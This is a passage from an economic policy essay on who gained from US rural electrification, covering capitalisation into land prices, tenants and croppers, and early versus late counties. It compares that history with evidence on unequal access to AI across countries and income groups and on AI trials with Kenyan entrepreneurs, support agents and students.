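The fourth premise of the precedent argument is that the gains from connection go to the underserved people themselves, and that connecting them late harms them. This may not hold in the United States, where many of the people who worked on farms didn't own them.

Economists use "incidence" to describe who ends up with a benefit or cost, which may not be the person who first receives or pays it. If a government gives tenants a housing allowance and landlords raise rents in response, part of the allowance goes to the landlords. For farms, the most important form of this shift is capitalisation, in which a local benefit raises land prices and so passes to landowners.

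### Rent, wages and the price of land

Kitchens and Fishback describe the process with a standard model of farm profits. Farms use labour, machinery, land and energy to grow a crop, which they sell at a price set on the world market. People can move between counties, but each county has a fixed amount of land. When electricity arrives, the change in a farm's yearly profit is:

productivity gain + saving on energy − rise in wages − rise in the cost of land

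Electric pumps and motors raise output, and electricity costs less than the fuel it replaces. But better farms attract more farmers and farm workers, who bid up the price of land, and other employers have to pay more to keep their staff. In the model, farmers could therefore gain or lose overall, and the money might go to landowners and workers instead.

Suppose a power line reaches two identical farms, one worked by its owner and the other by a tenant. Each farm produces $120 more a year and saves $20 on energy, but pays $40 more in wages, so at first both farmers are $100 better off. When the tenant's lease comes up for renewal, the landlord raises the rent by $80, because other tenants would now pay more for a farm with electricity.

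| Yearly change | Owner-operator | Tenant | Tenant's landlord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra output | +$120 | +$120 | |
| Saving on energy | +$20 | +$20 | |
| Higher wages for hired workers | −$40 | −$40 | |
| Higher rent | | −$80 | +$80 |
| Total | +$100 | +$20 | +$80 |

The owner-operator could also sell the farm. A buyer who wants a 5 percent return would pay $2,000 more for a farm that earns an extra $100 a year. If the buyer borrows the $2,000 at 5 percent, the interest uses up the $100. The gain goes to the person who owned the farm when the power line arrived, and later owners pay for it in the purchase price.

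Real tenants might do better than this. Rents can take years to catch up, and a tenant who pays half the crop as rent keeps half of any extra crop until the terms change. How far the rent rises also depends on whether the tenant could easily find another farm with electricity.

The model also leaves out people who buy food. It holds the crop price fixed, but if electricity raised output on millions of farms, food prices may have fallen and shoppers may have kept some of the gain. A study that compares counties can't detect this, because prices would fall in all of them.

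### What REA loans did for farm counties

Kitchens and Fishback tested the model on changes in 1,377 mostly rural counties between about 1930 and 1940. They asked whether counties with larger REA loans per farm did better, after allowing for other New Deal spending, distance from the grid and what the county was like beforehand. In counties with loans, the average was $77 per farm in 1967 prices. The table shows the estimated effect of a loan of that size.

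| Outcome | Effect of the average loan | Could it be chance? |
|---|---|---|
| Value of all farm products, per farm | +5.4% | very unlikely |
| Value of crops, per farm | +4.6% | unlikely |
| Value of land, per acre | +4.6% | unlikely |
| Value of machinery, per farm | +3.9% | unlikely |
| Days the farmer worked off the farm | −3.1% | unlikely |
| Hired workers per farm | +0.8% | quite possibly |
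| Retail sales per person | +3.1% | very unlikely |
| Average earnings of shop workers | −3.9% | borderline |
| Average earnings of factory workers | +1.5% | quite possibly |
| Infant mortality | −3.9% | borderline |

These percentages are averages over every farm in the county, including those that no line reached, so the effect on a farm that got power must have been larger. They are also relative to what would have happened without the loans. Land prices in the counties with loans fell by about a fifth over the decade, but landowners lost less than they otherwise would have.

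Land values rose at nearly the same rate as output, as they would if landowners took their usual share of a bigger harvest. The margins of error are wide, so this is only a rough inference. Census Bureau staff also doubted that farmers could value their land separately from their buildings, although the combined value rose by the same 4.6 percent.

There is little sign that people without land gained through their wages. Farms didn't clearly hire more workers, and shop workers seem to have earned slightly less. The study did not measure farm wages. Kitchens and Fishback point out that unemployment was so high in the 1930s that employers could find workers without paying more. If unemployment had been lower, more of the gain might have reached people without land.

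Families that rented kept the benefit of lower infant mortality, although a landlord can charge more for a house with clean running water. The estimated effect accounts for about 13 percent of the decline in infant deaths in these counties over the decade.

To check that loans hadn't simply gone to counties that were already pulling ahead, Kitchens and Fishback ran a placebo test, checking whether the loans of the late 1930s predicted changes in the 1920s, which they could not have caused. After adjusting for the counties' other characteristics, they found that the loans did not predict those earlier changes. In the unadjusted comparison, counties that later got loans had been falling behind in population and in the value of their farms, which would make the loans look less effective than they were.

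The test is reassuring, but it covers only some of the outcomes in the table and can't detect a difference that first appeared in the 1930s. A county where farmers could organise a cooperative might have recovered from the Depression faster even without power lines.

### New power plants and the price of farmland

*Short- and Long-Run Impacts of Rural Electrification* (Lewis and Severnini, 2017) also avoids the problem of who applied for loans, by using the opening of more than 600 large power plants between 1930 and 1960 instead. Counties close to a plant were cheaper to supply. Companies chose the sites for their coal, cooling water or river flow and for demand from cities, and rural customers used less than a tenth of the electricity. New plants therefore brought power closer to farms for reasons that had little to do with the farms.

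One study followed 2,162 rural counties and compared those where a new plant made the nearest source of power much closer with others in the same state. Farm employment and the farm population held up better where access improved, at a time when people were leaving farms everywhere. The total population didn't change, and a fall in factory jobs roughly cancelled out the extra farm jobs. Farmland prices, house prices and rents rose, but pay per worker on farms, in shops and in factories didn't clearly change.

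Tenants paid higher rents while their pay stayed the same, but their houses had also improved. If electricity only made farms more productive, employers would compete for workers, and both wages and land prices would rise. If it only made rural homes more pleasant, land prices would still rise, but wages would fall because people would accept less pay to live there. Lewis and Severnini conclude that electricity had both effects, and attribute about 60 percent of the benefit to better homes.

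They also estimate that access was worth $2,400 a year to the typical farm, in 1990 dollars, or 24 percent of its income. They derive this figure from the rise in land values. Their model assumes that people move until no county suits them better than any other, so workers who rent end up no better off and landowners keep the whole benefit. An advocate who cites the 24 percent as a gain to rural people is therefore citing a calculation that assigns all of it to landowners. In practice people don't move that freely, so tenants probably kept some of the gain.

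The estimate is probably too high as well. Bringing a plant ten miles closer raised the share of farms with electricity by only about a third of a percentage point and the value of farmland by 0.45 percent. Lewis and Severnini divide the second number by the first to get the effect of electricity, which implies that electrifying every farm in a county would more than double the price of its land. As with the slope of the land in South Africa, the division also magnifies any other effect. If a new plant raised land prices slightly by bringing a few jobs or better roads, the estimate would include that increase many times over. The results did hold up when they left out counties within 30 miles of a plant, and again when they left out the Tennessee Valley.

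Farmers' behaviour doesn't fit the figure easily either. An REA line cost about $7,200 a mile in the same 1990 dollars. If access was worth $2,400 a year, three farms would have recovered the cost of a mile of line in a year. Yet in 1940 hundreds of thousands of farms within a quarter mile of a line had no electricity in the house. Some of those families were tenants or couldn't afford the wiring, but it's hard to believe so many would have passed up something worth a quarter of their income.

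### Early and late counties after 1960

Lewis and Severnini found that the advantage of getting electricity early grew after 1960, when nearly every American farm had it. Among the counties where access had improved most, they compared those that saw most of the improvement by 1940 with those that saw it in the 1940s or 1950s. The two groups had developed similarly before 1930. By 2000 the early counties had 15 percent more people and 18 percent more jobs. Property prices were about the same in 1960, but by 1990 houses and land in the early counties cost 10 to 12 percent more.

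Their explanation is that early growth attracted later growth. Electricity made country life more like city life just as Americans were leaving the cities, and new suburbs grew where the houses already had modern services. Once a suburb had shops, schools and neighbours, it kept drawing people even after other counties had power.

Early counties close to a city and those far from one grew by similar amounts, but in different ways:

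| | Near a city | Far from a city |
|---|---|---|
| Farming | less farmland and fewer people on farms | 17% more people on farms and 15% more revenue per farm worker by 2000 |
| Property | large rises in house and land prices | generally higher prices and more house building |
| Residents | increasingly white and better educated | little change in the mix |

(All the comparisons are with late counties of the same kind.)

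In the remote counties, people who stayed in farming plausibly shared in the growth. Near the cities, a farmer who owned land could sell it to a developer at a good price, while a tenant on the same land would have had to leave. A February 2017 draft by Lewis and Severnini describes the people who moved to early counties as better educated, richer and disproportionately white. A county can therefore prosper without its original farm families doing so, and county data don't show what happened to families that moved away.

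The results for remote counties are also less settled than those for counties near cities. The February draft found that lasting growth was concentrated near cities and that the expansion of farming was short-lived. The December version reported growth in the remote counties, using a comparison that leaves out some of the adjustments for nearby cities. Lewis and Severnini say that adding them gives similar but less precise results.

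Lewis and Severnini also changed their view of who lost out. Their 2016 draft, *The Value of Rural Electricity*, stressed losses in the towns. It argued that farmers' demand for land drove up house prices, which pushed out people and businesses and slowed urban population growth by 17 percent. But when they allowed for how many farms had a paved road nearby in 1930, the effect on urban population and jobs shrank to about a quarter and could have been due to chance. The final version, *Short- and long-run impacts of rural electrification* (2020), concludes that rural electrification had little short-run effect on the rest of the local economy. It keeps the long-run findings for both kinds of county.

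Some of the early counties' growth must still have reduced growth elsewhere. People who moved to a suburb in one county would probably have moved to a suburb somewhere else otherwise. The study is good evidence that getting power late held a county back compared with its neighbours, but it doesn't show that the country would have been 15 percent bigger or richer if every county had got power in the 1930s.

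### Landlords and croppers in the Clay Hills

County studies can't show what happened inside a farm with several families on it. Gaines and Davis (1952), in *Electricity on farms in the clay hills area of Mississippi*, come much closer with a survey of a poor cotton district of 19 counties. They sent interviewers to a random sample of farms in the summer of 1950, analysed 500 that had been connected by January 1949, and collected the farms' electricity records from the suppliers, mostly cooperatives.

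The survey covered only electrified farms, so every farmer's own house had electricity. Many of these farms also had houses where croppers and labourers lived, and only 55 percent of those houses had wiring.

Across the whole district, the share must have been lower, because the survey left out farms without power. About 26,000 of the district's roughly 48,000 working farms had electricity at the start of 1949. If croppers and labourers were spread evenly over all the farms, about 30 percent of their houses would have had it. (The true figure may be higher, since croppers tended to live on larger farms, which may have got power sooner.)

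Gaines and Davis recorded four reasons for leaving the houses without wiring:

- The croppers didn't want to be responsible for the electricity bill.
- The houses were in such poor condition that they weren't worth wiring.
- The houses were empty much of the time.
- The farmers were replacing croppers with machines.

The interviewers usually spoke to the farmer, so even the reason about the bill is probably a landlord's account of what croppers wanted. It is still believable, because the minimum bill in the southern part of the district was $1.95 a month, or $23.40 a year, however little electricity a family used.

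A landlord's strongest reason not to wire a cropper's house would have been a plan to replace the cropper, since he had no reason to spend $50 wiring a house he expected to be empty in two years. Between 1930 and 1950, cropper units in the district fell from 18,777 to 9,350, while tractors rose from 1,449 to 8,570. Tractors and a shift away from cotton contributed much more to the croppers' departure than electricity did, but many of the poorest people therefore left the farms before they could benefit from electricity.

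### How much each group used

Among farms with power, richer farmers and owners used the most. But a large farm might have had several wired houses, so the figures for whole farms exaggerate the difference between families. The table therefore also shows use per wired house, calculated from the survey's averages.

| Group in 1949 | Farms | kWh per farm | kWh per wired house | Cost per kWh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
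| Income under $2,000 | 150 | 869 | 870 | 4.0 cents |
| Income $2,000 to $3,999 | 248 | 1,287 | 1,070 | 3.4 cents |
| Income $4,000 or more | 102 | 2,918 | 1,460 | 2.6 cents |
| Owners | 441 | 1,588 | 1,220 | 3.1 cents |
| Tenants paying cash rent | 20 | 897 | 750 | 4.3 cents |
| Tenants paying a share of the crop | 39 | 724 | 720 | 3.7 cents |

Farms in the top income group used more than three times as much electricity as those in the bottom group, but only about 1.7 times as much per house. Farm size made almost no difference to use per house. Farms of 380 acres or more used 3,991 kilowatt-hours, compared with 1,257 on farms of 10 to 29 acres, but the largest farms had an average of four wired houses, so they used about 1,000 kilowatt-hours per house. Their owners presumably used a lot more than that and their croppers a lot less.

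Poorer families also paid more for each unit. The cooperatives charged less per kilowatt-hour as use increased, to encourage farmers to buy more appliances. In the southern counties, the first 20 kilowatt-hours of the month cost almost 10 cents each, and each one above 200 cost 1.5 cents. Lifeline tariffs, which are common in poorer countries today, do the reverse and charge less for the first units. Electricity took 2.4 percent of farm income in the lowest group and 1.0 percent in the highest.

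Tenants lacked the equipment that saved the most work. Of the 500 farms, 179 had running water from an electric pump, and all 179 were run by owners. A quarter of owners had an electric stove, but only two of the 59 tenants did. The only electric farm equipment on any tenant's farm was a heater for chicks. As with wiring, a tenant who paid for a pump and pipes would have been improving the landlord's property. Tenants also had lower incomes and mostly grew cotton, which needed little electricity, so ownership can't be the whole reason they had less equipment.

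These averages cover very different households. Among the farms connected before 1943, income explained only about 6 percent of the variation in electricity use. In Pontotoc County, two owners of similar age had cotton farms of similar size and income and nearly the same appliances, but one used 671 kilowatt-hours and the other 4,245.

Electricity hadn't done much for farm production in any group. Gaines and Davis estimate that the average farm used only 66 of its 1,494 kilowatt-hours for farm work. The rest went to lights, irons, radios, refrigerators and other household uses. This is somewhat better for tenants than the worked example suggests, because whoever lives in a house gets to use its lights and refrigerator.

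Landlords could still charge for those comforts. Four tenants told interviewers they would pay more rent for a farm with electricity, and another 19 said they wouldn't live on a farm without it. Eight farmers said they couldn't get satisfactory tenants unless they provided it. One farmer thought electricity had added $25 an acre to the market value of his farm, which would be $2,700 on the average owner's 108 acres. These remarks are consistent with capitalisation, but the survey didn't record rents, so it can't show how much of the benefit landlords took back.

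### Being late to connect

Farms connected before 1943 used an average of 2,120 kilowatt-hours in 1949, compared with 1,242 on farms connected later. The earlier group included more dairy farms and more high-income farms, which explains part of the gap. Most of the rest is probably because those farms had had electricity for longer. Farms connected in 1940 used 409 kilowatt-hours in their first full year, but they gradually bought appliances and used 1,918 in 1949.

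Farms that connected later used more electricity from the start. Those connected in 1948 used 1,145 kilowatt-hours in their first full year, nearly three times what the 1940 group used in theirs. They had better incomes and more appliances to choose from, and they had seen what their neighbours did with electricity. Gaines and Davis expected later farms to skip much of the "long process of adaptation". Families that connected late therefore seem to have caught up much faster than counties that did.

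The years of waiting were still a real loss. By Lewis and Severnini's figures, a washing machine saved about nine hours of work a week. A family that got power ten years after its neighbours did more than 4,000 extra hours of laundry by hand. (American women as a whole didn't spend less time on housework in this period, because they used the time saved for other work in the home, including looking after children.)

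### The electric circus

Families needed to know what electricity could do before they would spend money on appliances, and the REA tried to teach them. From 1939 to 1941 it took a show that people called the electric circus to more than 60 places around the country. In *Women work particularly well in community organizations*, Plutshack, Merck and Free describe the show's visit to Comanche County, Texas, in December 1939. Hundreds of people came to a big tent on a farm to see electric stoves, refrigerators and washing machines, while engineers outside showed how small motors could grind feed and shell corn. The programme included a cooking contest, and the local REA women's club served hot meals from an all-electric lunch tent.

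The REA had a financial reason for the show. Many farmers who joined a cooperative bought only lights, and if members used too little electricity, the cooperative couldn't repay its loan. Manufacturers such as General Electric and Westinghouse supplied the appliances and got access to new customers. The show seems to have worked, since living within reach of it raised a household's use by up to 90 kilowatt-hours a year, about 15 percent of what a typical customer on REA-financed lines used at the time.

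The REA also ran appliance schools for women. Thirty-five women came to the first day of a four-day school in Comanche County, where they cooked on electric stoves, tested irons and compared the cost of running an electric stove with that of the gas or wood-burning stoves they had at home. Clara Nale, the REA's chief home economist, found that the women did far more farm work than the agency had assumed. They asked so many questions about plumbing and wiring that she criticised her colleagues for promoting water pumps for the fields while neglecting pipes in the house.

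Plutshack and her co-authors looked up the club's members in the census and found that the women were white and fairly well off. Eighty percent of their households owned their homes, while 57 percent of Texas farmers were tenants in 1935. The REA had sought out clubs and associations whose members could afford appliances, and had much less to do with the groups that poorer families belonged to.

One club of about 30 women is a small sample, and its members were almost certainly all white because Comanche was a sundown county, meaning that it kept Black people from living there. But the REA chose to stop in Comanche, and Plutshack and colleagues found almost nothing in the home economists' papers about whether the programmes reached Black farmers anywhere. The agency offered advice as a complement to electricity, mainly to people who already had the money to act on it.

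The women had wider aims. On the last day they talked mostly about better lighting and hot lunches in the local schools, and they agreed to start there. A lit classroom helps a tenant's child as much as a landowner's, and a landlord cannot charge more rent for it. School lighting was probably one of the more evenly shared gains from electrification, although nobody seems to have measured how it was shared.

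### Which inequalities narrowed

The gap between town and country narrowed the most, since nearly every farm had electricity by the mid-1950s. Farm families got light, refrigeration and, more slowly, running water. But pay in the newly electrified counties didn't clearly rise, so farm families caught up with the towns more in living conditions than in pay.

Poorer states took longer to catch up. In 1935 electricity reached 1 percent of farms in Mississippi and 11 percent nationally. This 10-point gap had grown to 27 points by 1945 and was still 22 points in 1951. Part of the gap is an artefact of counting, because the census treated each cropper's plot as a separate farm and Mississippi had many croppers. Even so, the croppers on plots without electricity had none at home.

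Electrification created a new inequality between owners and tenants. When almost no farm in Mississippi had power, a landlord and his croppers both used kerosene lamps. Fifteen years later, on farms with power, every landlord had electric light but only about half of croppers did. Owners also gained from higher land values, while tenants could not. The evidence for the rise in land values is fairly strong, but the evidence on tenants is much weaker, since it comes mainly from one district in one year and from interviews with landlords. No study here followed tenants' rents and incomes before and after a power line arrived, which would be needed to measure their share of the gain.

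The gap between early and late counties grew for decades after everyone had power. This supports the fourth premise's claim that delay is harmful, at least for places. The rest of the premise holds only in part. Farm families who got electricity gained comfort, time and probably better health for their children. But the financial gains went largely to landowners, and the people who started out poorest were the least likely to own land.

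## Who has access to AI and who gains from it

In 1950, the poorest people on farms in the Mississippi hills were the least likely to have electric light. Whether AI is spreading in the same way depends on the measure. Poor countries trail rich ones in the number of people who use AI at all, but that number is growing about as fast in both. The gap is much larger, and probably growing, in how much people use AI and what they use it for. Neither measure shows whether poorer people gain from AI once they have it. The best evidence on that comes from trials that gave AI to some people and not to others.

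### Electricity, internet and language

Access to AI has more requirements than access to electricity had. A person needs electricity, a device, a data connection, and a service that operates in their country and works in their language. Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) compares the coverage of several of these in the "Global North" (the rich industrial countries) and the "Global South" (most of the rest).

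| Share of people | Global North | Global South |
|---|---|---|
| Have electricity | 98.1% | 88.9% |
| Use the internet | 90.1% | 65.7% |
| Have basic digital skills | 70.1% | 48.2% |
| Used generative AI in early 2026 | 27.5% | 15.4% |

About a third of people in the South are offline, and most of those have electricity. Roughly half are online but didn't use AI, though this estimate is imprecise because the AI figures cover people aged 15 to 64 and the internet figures cover everyone. These online non-users are in a similar position to Kenya's under-grid households, who lived near a power line but had no connection. But the Kenyan households faced a charge of about $400, whereas someone with a phone and a data plan can usually open a chatbot account for free, so the price of an account is unlikely to be what stops most of them.

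If people in the South were online at the North's rate, and the same share of the South's internet users used AI as now, about 21 percent of people in the South would use AI. That would close nearly half of the gap with the North. Some of this effect comes from the method, since Microsoft uses each country's internet access to estimate its number of AI users.

The *AI Diffusion Report*, an earlier Microsoft publication, puts the number of people who lack the basics needed to use AI at nearly four billion, half the world. The percentages in the table imply that only about 2.4 billion people are offline. Adding people who are online but lack basic digital skills brings the total close to the report's figure. Skills complement coverage but are not part of it, and the distinction matters for policy because a government can't fix a lack of skills by building phone masts.

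Language is a separate barrier. In countries such as Malawi and Laos, where most people speak a language with little written material for training models, fewer people use AI than income and internet access would predict.

The language barrier to using AI has fallen quickly for some languages. Microsoft reports that an OpenAI model from 2023 scored about 50 percent in Japanese and 70 percent in English on a standard test of general knowledge. By August 2025, GPT-5 scored 87 percent in Japanese and 85 percent in English on a harder test. The share of Japanese people using AI rose by about a third between the first half of 2025 and early 2026. Japan's government was also promoting AI at the time, so the models' better Japanese can't explain the whole increase. AI use also surged in South Korea after the release of GPT-5, which was much better at Korean.

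Japan and South Korea are rich markets, which gave AI companies a strong incentive to improve their products in Japanese and Korean. Malawi is too poor to provide the same incentive. Laos is a more encouraging case because its share of users grew by 31 percent over the same period, although from a low base.

### How many people use AI

Microsoft has published four sets of figures that can be compared. The newest, for the second quarter of 2026, appear in a Thai news report by InfoQuest (2026).

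| Period | North | South | Gap in points | North divided by South |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 22.9% | 13.1% | 9.8 | 1.75 |
| Second half of 2025 | 24.7% | 14.1% | 10.6 | 1.75 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 27.5% | 15.4% | 12.1 | 1.79 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 28.8% | 16.2% | 12.6 | 1.78 |

The number of AI users grew by about a quarter in both the North and the South, so the North's share has stayed at a little under 1.8 times the South's. Microsoft describes the gap as widening, which is true in percentage points because the North started from a higher share.

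The lag is also short compared with the lag in electrification. The Global South gained about three percentage points in a year, and at that pace it would reach the Global North's present level in about four years. American farms took 24 years to reach the level of electrification that towns had in 1930. The comparison favours AI, because trying a chatbot once is a much smaller step than wiring a farmhouse, and the North's level will have risen in four years. Still, the market does not appear to be bringing basic AI to poor countries decades late.

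AI use varies widely between countries. In the second quarter, 73.3 percent of working-age people used AI in the United Arab Emirates, compared with 13.4 percent in Thailand. The United States ranked only 21st in the world, at 33.0 percent, according to IT之家's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026), a Chinese report on the same release. iAfrica reports that South Africa led Africa in the first quarter with 23.1 percent, followed by Namibia and Botswana with about 15 percent. Nigeria had 10.1 percent.

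Microsoft counts as a user anyone aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product during the period. It estimates the number from data collected by its own software, adjusting for the kinds of device people have in each country. The figures are therefore probably least reliable where most people go online by phone, which includes much of Africa. Microsoft also counts someone who asked one question in three months the same as a programmer who runs AI agents all day.

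*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), which drew on OpenAI's data, found that use of ChatGPT grew faster in low- and middle-income countries than in rich ones over the year to May 2025. The data covered only one product, and use in many poorer countries had started from almost nothing. But ChatGPT was the most popular chatbot, so the finding is some evidence against the view that poor countries were being left out altogether.

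### How much they use it, and for what

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publishes a regular Economic Index that measures the amount of use rather than the number of users. According to the September 2025 edition, people in Singapore used Claude 4.6 times as much as expected from their share of the population. The figure was 0.27 in India and 0.2 in Nigeria.

By this measure, a person in Singapore used Claude 23 times as much as a person in Nigeria. By Microsoft's count of users, the ratio is about six. The two ratios aren't strictly comparable, because their dates differ by some months and Claude is one product that is especially popular with programmers. Anthropic's data also excludes people who use only other chatbots, but the choice of chatbot is unlikely to explain all of such a large difference.

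Inequality between countries has also grown slightly on this measure. In its March edition, Anthropic (2026) adjusted each country's use for population and found that the top 20 countries accounted for 48 percent of the total, up from 45 percent three months earlier. A change that small over three months could reverse.

People in poorer countries also use Claude for different things. In its January edition, Anthropic (2026) found that coursework made up the largest share of use in the poorest countries. That might be good news if students there have found a cheap tutor, but it might also mean that few people outside universities have found a use for Claude.

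Tokens are a finer measure of AI use than conversations, because a request for a recipe and a request for a working app each count as one conversation. Rosalsky (2026) reports in *AI tokens could become the kilowatt-hour of the AI age* that economists have begun to use tokens to track the spread of AI through the economy. Anthropic (2026) estimated in its June edition how many tokens different kinds of work use. It matched each work conversation to the occupation that usually does that task, then compared the best-paid third of occupations with the worst-paid third.

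| Best-paid third compared with worst-paid third | |
|---|---|
| Tokens per conversation | 2.07 times as many |
| Messages back and forth | 1.53 times as many |
| Output in each reply | 1.34 times as much |
| Conversations that turn on extended reasoning | 34% compared with 31% |

About 44 percent of the link between an occupation's wages and the tokens used in conversations about its tasks comes from what people ask for. A conversation that builds an app uses more than three times as many tokens as the median conversation and about fifteen times as many as a typical explanation. The link has large exceptions. For example, pharmacists earn nearly three times as much as statistical assistants, but conversations about pharmacists' tasks use only a twentieth as many tokens.

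Anthropic classified tasks rather than people, so a student writing a marketing plan counts as a marketing manager. But the comparison leaves out Claude Code, where programmers hand long jobs to an agent. Opus, Anthropic's strongest class of model at the time, handled 54 percent of sessions there but only 10 percent of ordinary conversations. If Claude Code were included, the difference between well-paid and badly paid work would probably be well over twofold.

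The heaviest kinds of use are also growing much faster than the number of users. Microsoft reports that the monthly number of code changes involving AI agents on GitHub, a site where programmers share their work, rose from 83,000 to 2.3 million between May 2025 and March 2026. Over roughly the same period, the share of the world's working-age people who used AI rose from about 15 to 18 percent. Axios' *Haves, have-nots and know-nots* (2026) makes the same point about the newest models, which companies designed for coding, research and cybersecurity work that most Americans will never see. These figures make it likely that inequality of use is growing, but this isn't certain because nobody has published a worldwide breakdown of token use by income.

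### Gaps inside the United States

The gap in Claude use between American states is shrinking. The ten states that use Claude most accounted for 40 percent of population-adjusted use in late 2025 and 38 percent a few months later. PPC Land, which covers online marketing, reported that the other states were still catching up, but more slowly than before.

American workers differ widely in how much they use AI at work. *AI at Work* (2026) reports a survey by Groundwork Collaborative, a progressive advocacy group, and the polling firm Ipsos. Half of workers who earn less than $50,000 and have no degree never use AI at work, while 80 percent of graduates use it at least occasionally. Among white-collar workers, 54 percent use it at least once a month, compared with 21 percent of blue-collar workers.

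The survey covered only use at work, so it misses a cleaner who uses a chatbot at home to fill in a benefits form. It also doesn't show that low-paid workers lack access. Many of them do physical jobs in which a chatbot would be of little use even with a free subscription, just as cotton farmers in Mississippi had few uses for an electric motor.

InternetUA's *Багаті забирають більше від ШІ* (2026) describes a Hong Kong Baptist University study of 10,087 American adults' answers to a Pew Research Center survey. People with higher incomes and more education understood AI better and used it more often, and education was the strongest predictor. Education may partly reflect the kind of job a person has, so a course on AI might not close the gap.

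In August 2026, The Washington Post's *The rich are getting richer in a whole new way* reported mounting evidence that AI is "helping the richest people and cities pull further ahead". Frazier relies on this report in his case for a token floor, and quotes its finding that "disadvantaged regions have lagged behind". This is compatible with the convergence between states, because a city can pull ahead of the rest of its own state. But heavy use in rich places doesn't show that AI is making them richer, just as the higher wealth of households with electricity in western Kenya didn't show that electricity had made them richer.

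None of these figures separates rural people from urban ones, which is awkward for an argument that starts from rural electrification. The Federation of American Scientists' *Making Rural Communities Visible in Artificial Intelligence Through Rural Proofing*, a policy memo about Kansas, cites a 2025 research review that found health-care models perform worse in rural settings. One cause is a shortage of rural data. Another is that rural people visit clinics less often because clinics are far away, and a model can wrongly treat this as a lack of need. North Carolina's planners made a similar mistake in 1934 if they took the low expected demand of poor Black households as a reason to build elsewhere.

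### The "token divide"

Tom Wheeler, who chaired the Federal Communications Commission under President Obama, warns in *The AI revolution threatens a 'token divide'* that falling prices alone won't close the emerging gap in AI use, which he describes as a divide "in access to intelligence itself".

The phrase fits the difference between a law firm that can pay for agents to work through thousands of documents and a tenant who runs out of free messages. It doesn't fit the half of people in the Global South who are online and didn't use AI, since they hadn't run out of tokens.

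The situations of both groups give some support to Wheeler's claim about prices, for different reasons. Basic use is already free for the non-users, so lower prices can't do much for them. They are more likely to need skills, a service in their own language, or a reason to try it. The people who run out of tokens would benefit from lower prices, but so would the law firm, which might respond by buying many more. Everyone would then use more AI, and the ratio between their use might not change. Whether that would be harmful depends on the setting. A tenant and a landlord's lawyer are opponents, so the gap between them matters in itself, while a family using AI to plan meals loses nothing when a bank uses more.

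The World Bank's *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not* lists weaknesses in electricity, connectivity, data, skills, management and institutions as reasons why countries differ in how much they gain from AI. Studies of rural electrification, after decades of power-line construction, likewise found that the gains from access depend on what else is in place.

### An AI adviser for Kenyan businesses

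The best-known trial in a poor country took place in Kenya, as the electricity experiment did. Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2023), in *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, randomly gave 640 small-business owners either an AI mentor, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4 and answered questions over WhatsApp, or a standard business guide. They then tracked revenues and profits for five months.

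On average, the AI mentor made no detectable difference. But owners whose businesses had been doing well beforehand did about 20 percent better with the mentor, while those whose businesses had been doing poorly did about 10 percent worse. A subsidy that gave every owner the same tool would therefore have widened the gap between them. The result for the weaker owners is also more worrying than anything in the electricity experiment, where families who got a free connection were neither richer nor poorer for it.

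In a revised version of the paper, the researchers lowered their estimates to a gain of just over 15 percent and a loss of about 8 percent. They found that the two groups had asked similar questions and received similar advice, and that the difference in results came from which advice the owners chose and how they carried it out. They had first thought that the weaker owners asked for help with much harder problems. If an adviser suggests five ideas to a shopkeeper, of which two suit the shop and one would lose money, an owner with good judgement picks out the two that suit it.

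Under this second explanation, the weaker owners lack judgement about their own businesses, which is close to the skill the adviser was supposed to replace. Some training in how to use a chatbot might have been enough if they had only been asking the wrong questions, but it may not fix poor judgement. A stronger model could help by making fewer bad suggestions, and the models of late 2026 are far stronger than GPT-4. But a model still can't see the shop, and it would take another trial to show whether the weaker owners would now gain.

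### Trials where the least skilled gained most

Several well-known studies of office work found, by contrast, that AI helped weaker workers most. Noy and Zhang (2023), in *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, gave 453 college-educated professionals short writing tasks from their own fields and let a random half use ChatGPT. Those with ChatGPT took about 40 percent less time, and graders rated their work 18 percent higher. The weaker writers improved most, which narrowed the gap between them and the stronger writers.

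*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied 5,172 customer-support agents, many of them in the Philippines, as their company introduced an AI assistant that suggested replies. With the assistant, agents resolved 15 percent more problems per hour on average. New and less skilled agents gained much more, while the most experienced became slightly faster but the quality of their work fell slightly. The company introduced the assistant in stages rather than at random, so the evidence is somewhat weaker than that from a randomised trial, but it comes from real work over many months.

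The type of task probably explains most of the difference from the Kenyan results. A support agent's problem usually has a known solution, and the assistant had learned from conversations handled by the company's best agents, so a new agent could copy its suggestion and be right. A Kenyan shopkeeper's problem had no known solution, so copying was risky. If so, AI narrows gaps between users on tasks where it supplies the answer, but widens them where users have to judge the answer themselves.

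The samples differ as well. Everyone in the writing study had been to college, and every support agent had passed a company's hiring process and worked under a manager, so "least skilled" in those two studies means the least skilled of a fairly capable group. The weaker Kenyan business owners had no employer to train them or notice bad advice. They are closer to the people a subsidy for access would need to reach.

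### AI tutors

Trials in schools have produced more encouraging results for poor places. In Nigeria, De Simone and colleagues (2025), in *From Chalkboards to Chatbots*, tested a six-week after-school programme in which secondary students practised English with Microsoft's Copilot under a teacher's guidance. Students randomly offered a place scored 0.23 standard deviations higher in English than those who were not, and 0.31 higher on the whole test, which also covered digital skills and knowledge of AI.

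The World Bank study put the gain from six weeks of lessons at one and a half to two years of ordinary schooling. The figure is so large partly because a typical student there learns little in a year. The comparison group got no extra lessons, so some of the gain could have come from the additional hours with a teacher rather than from the AI. All kinds of students benefited, but those who started with better marks gained more, as the stronger businesses did in Kenya. Girls also gained more than boys.

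Henkel and colleagues (2024), in *Effective and Scalable Math Support*, studied a simpler tool in Ghana, a maths tutor called Rori that works over WhatsApp on basic phones and slow connections. About 1,000 students took part, and those with the tutor had two half-hour sessions a week for eight months. Their maths improved by 0.37 standard deviations more than that of students who had only normal lessons. The researchers assigned whole schools, only 11 in total, to one group or the other, so one unusually good school could have affected the result. As in Nigeria, the students with the tutor also spent more time on the subject.

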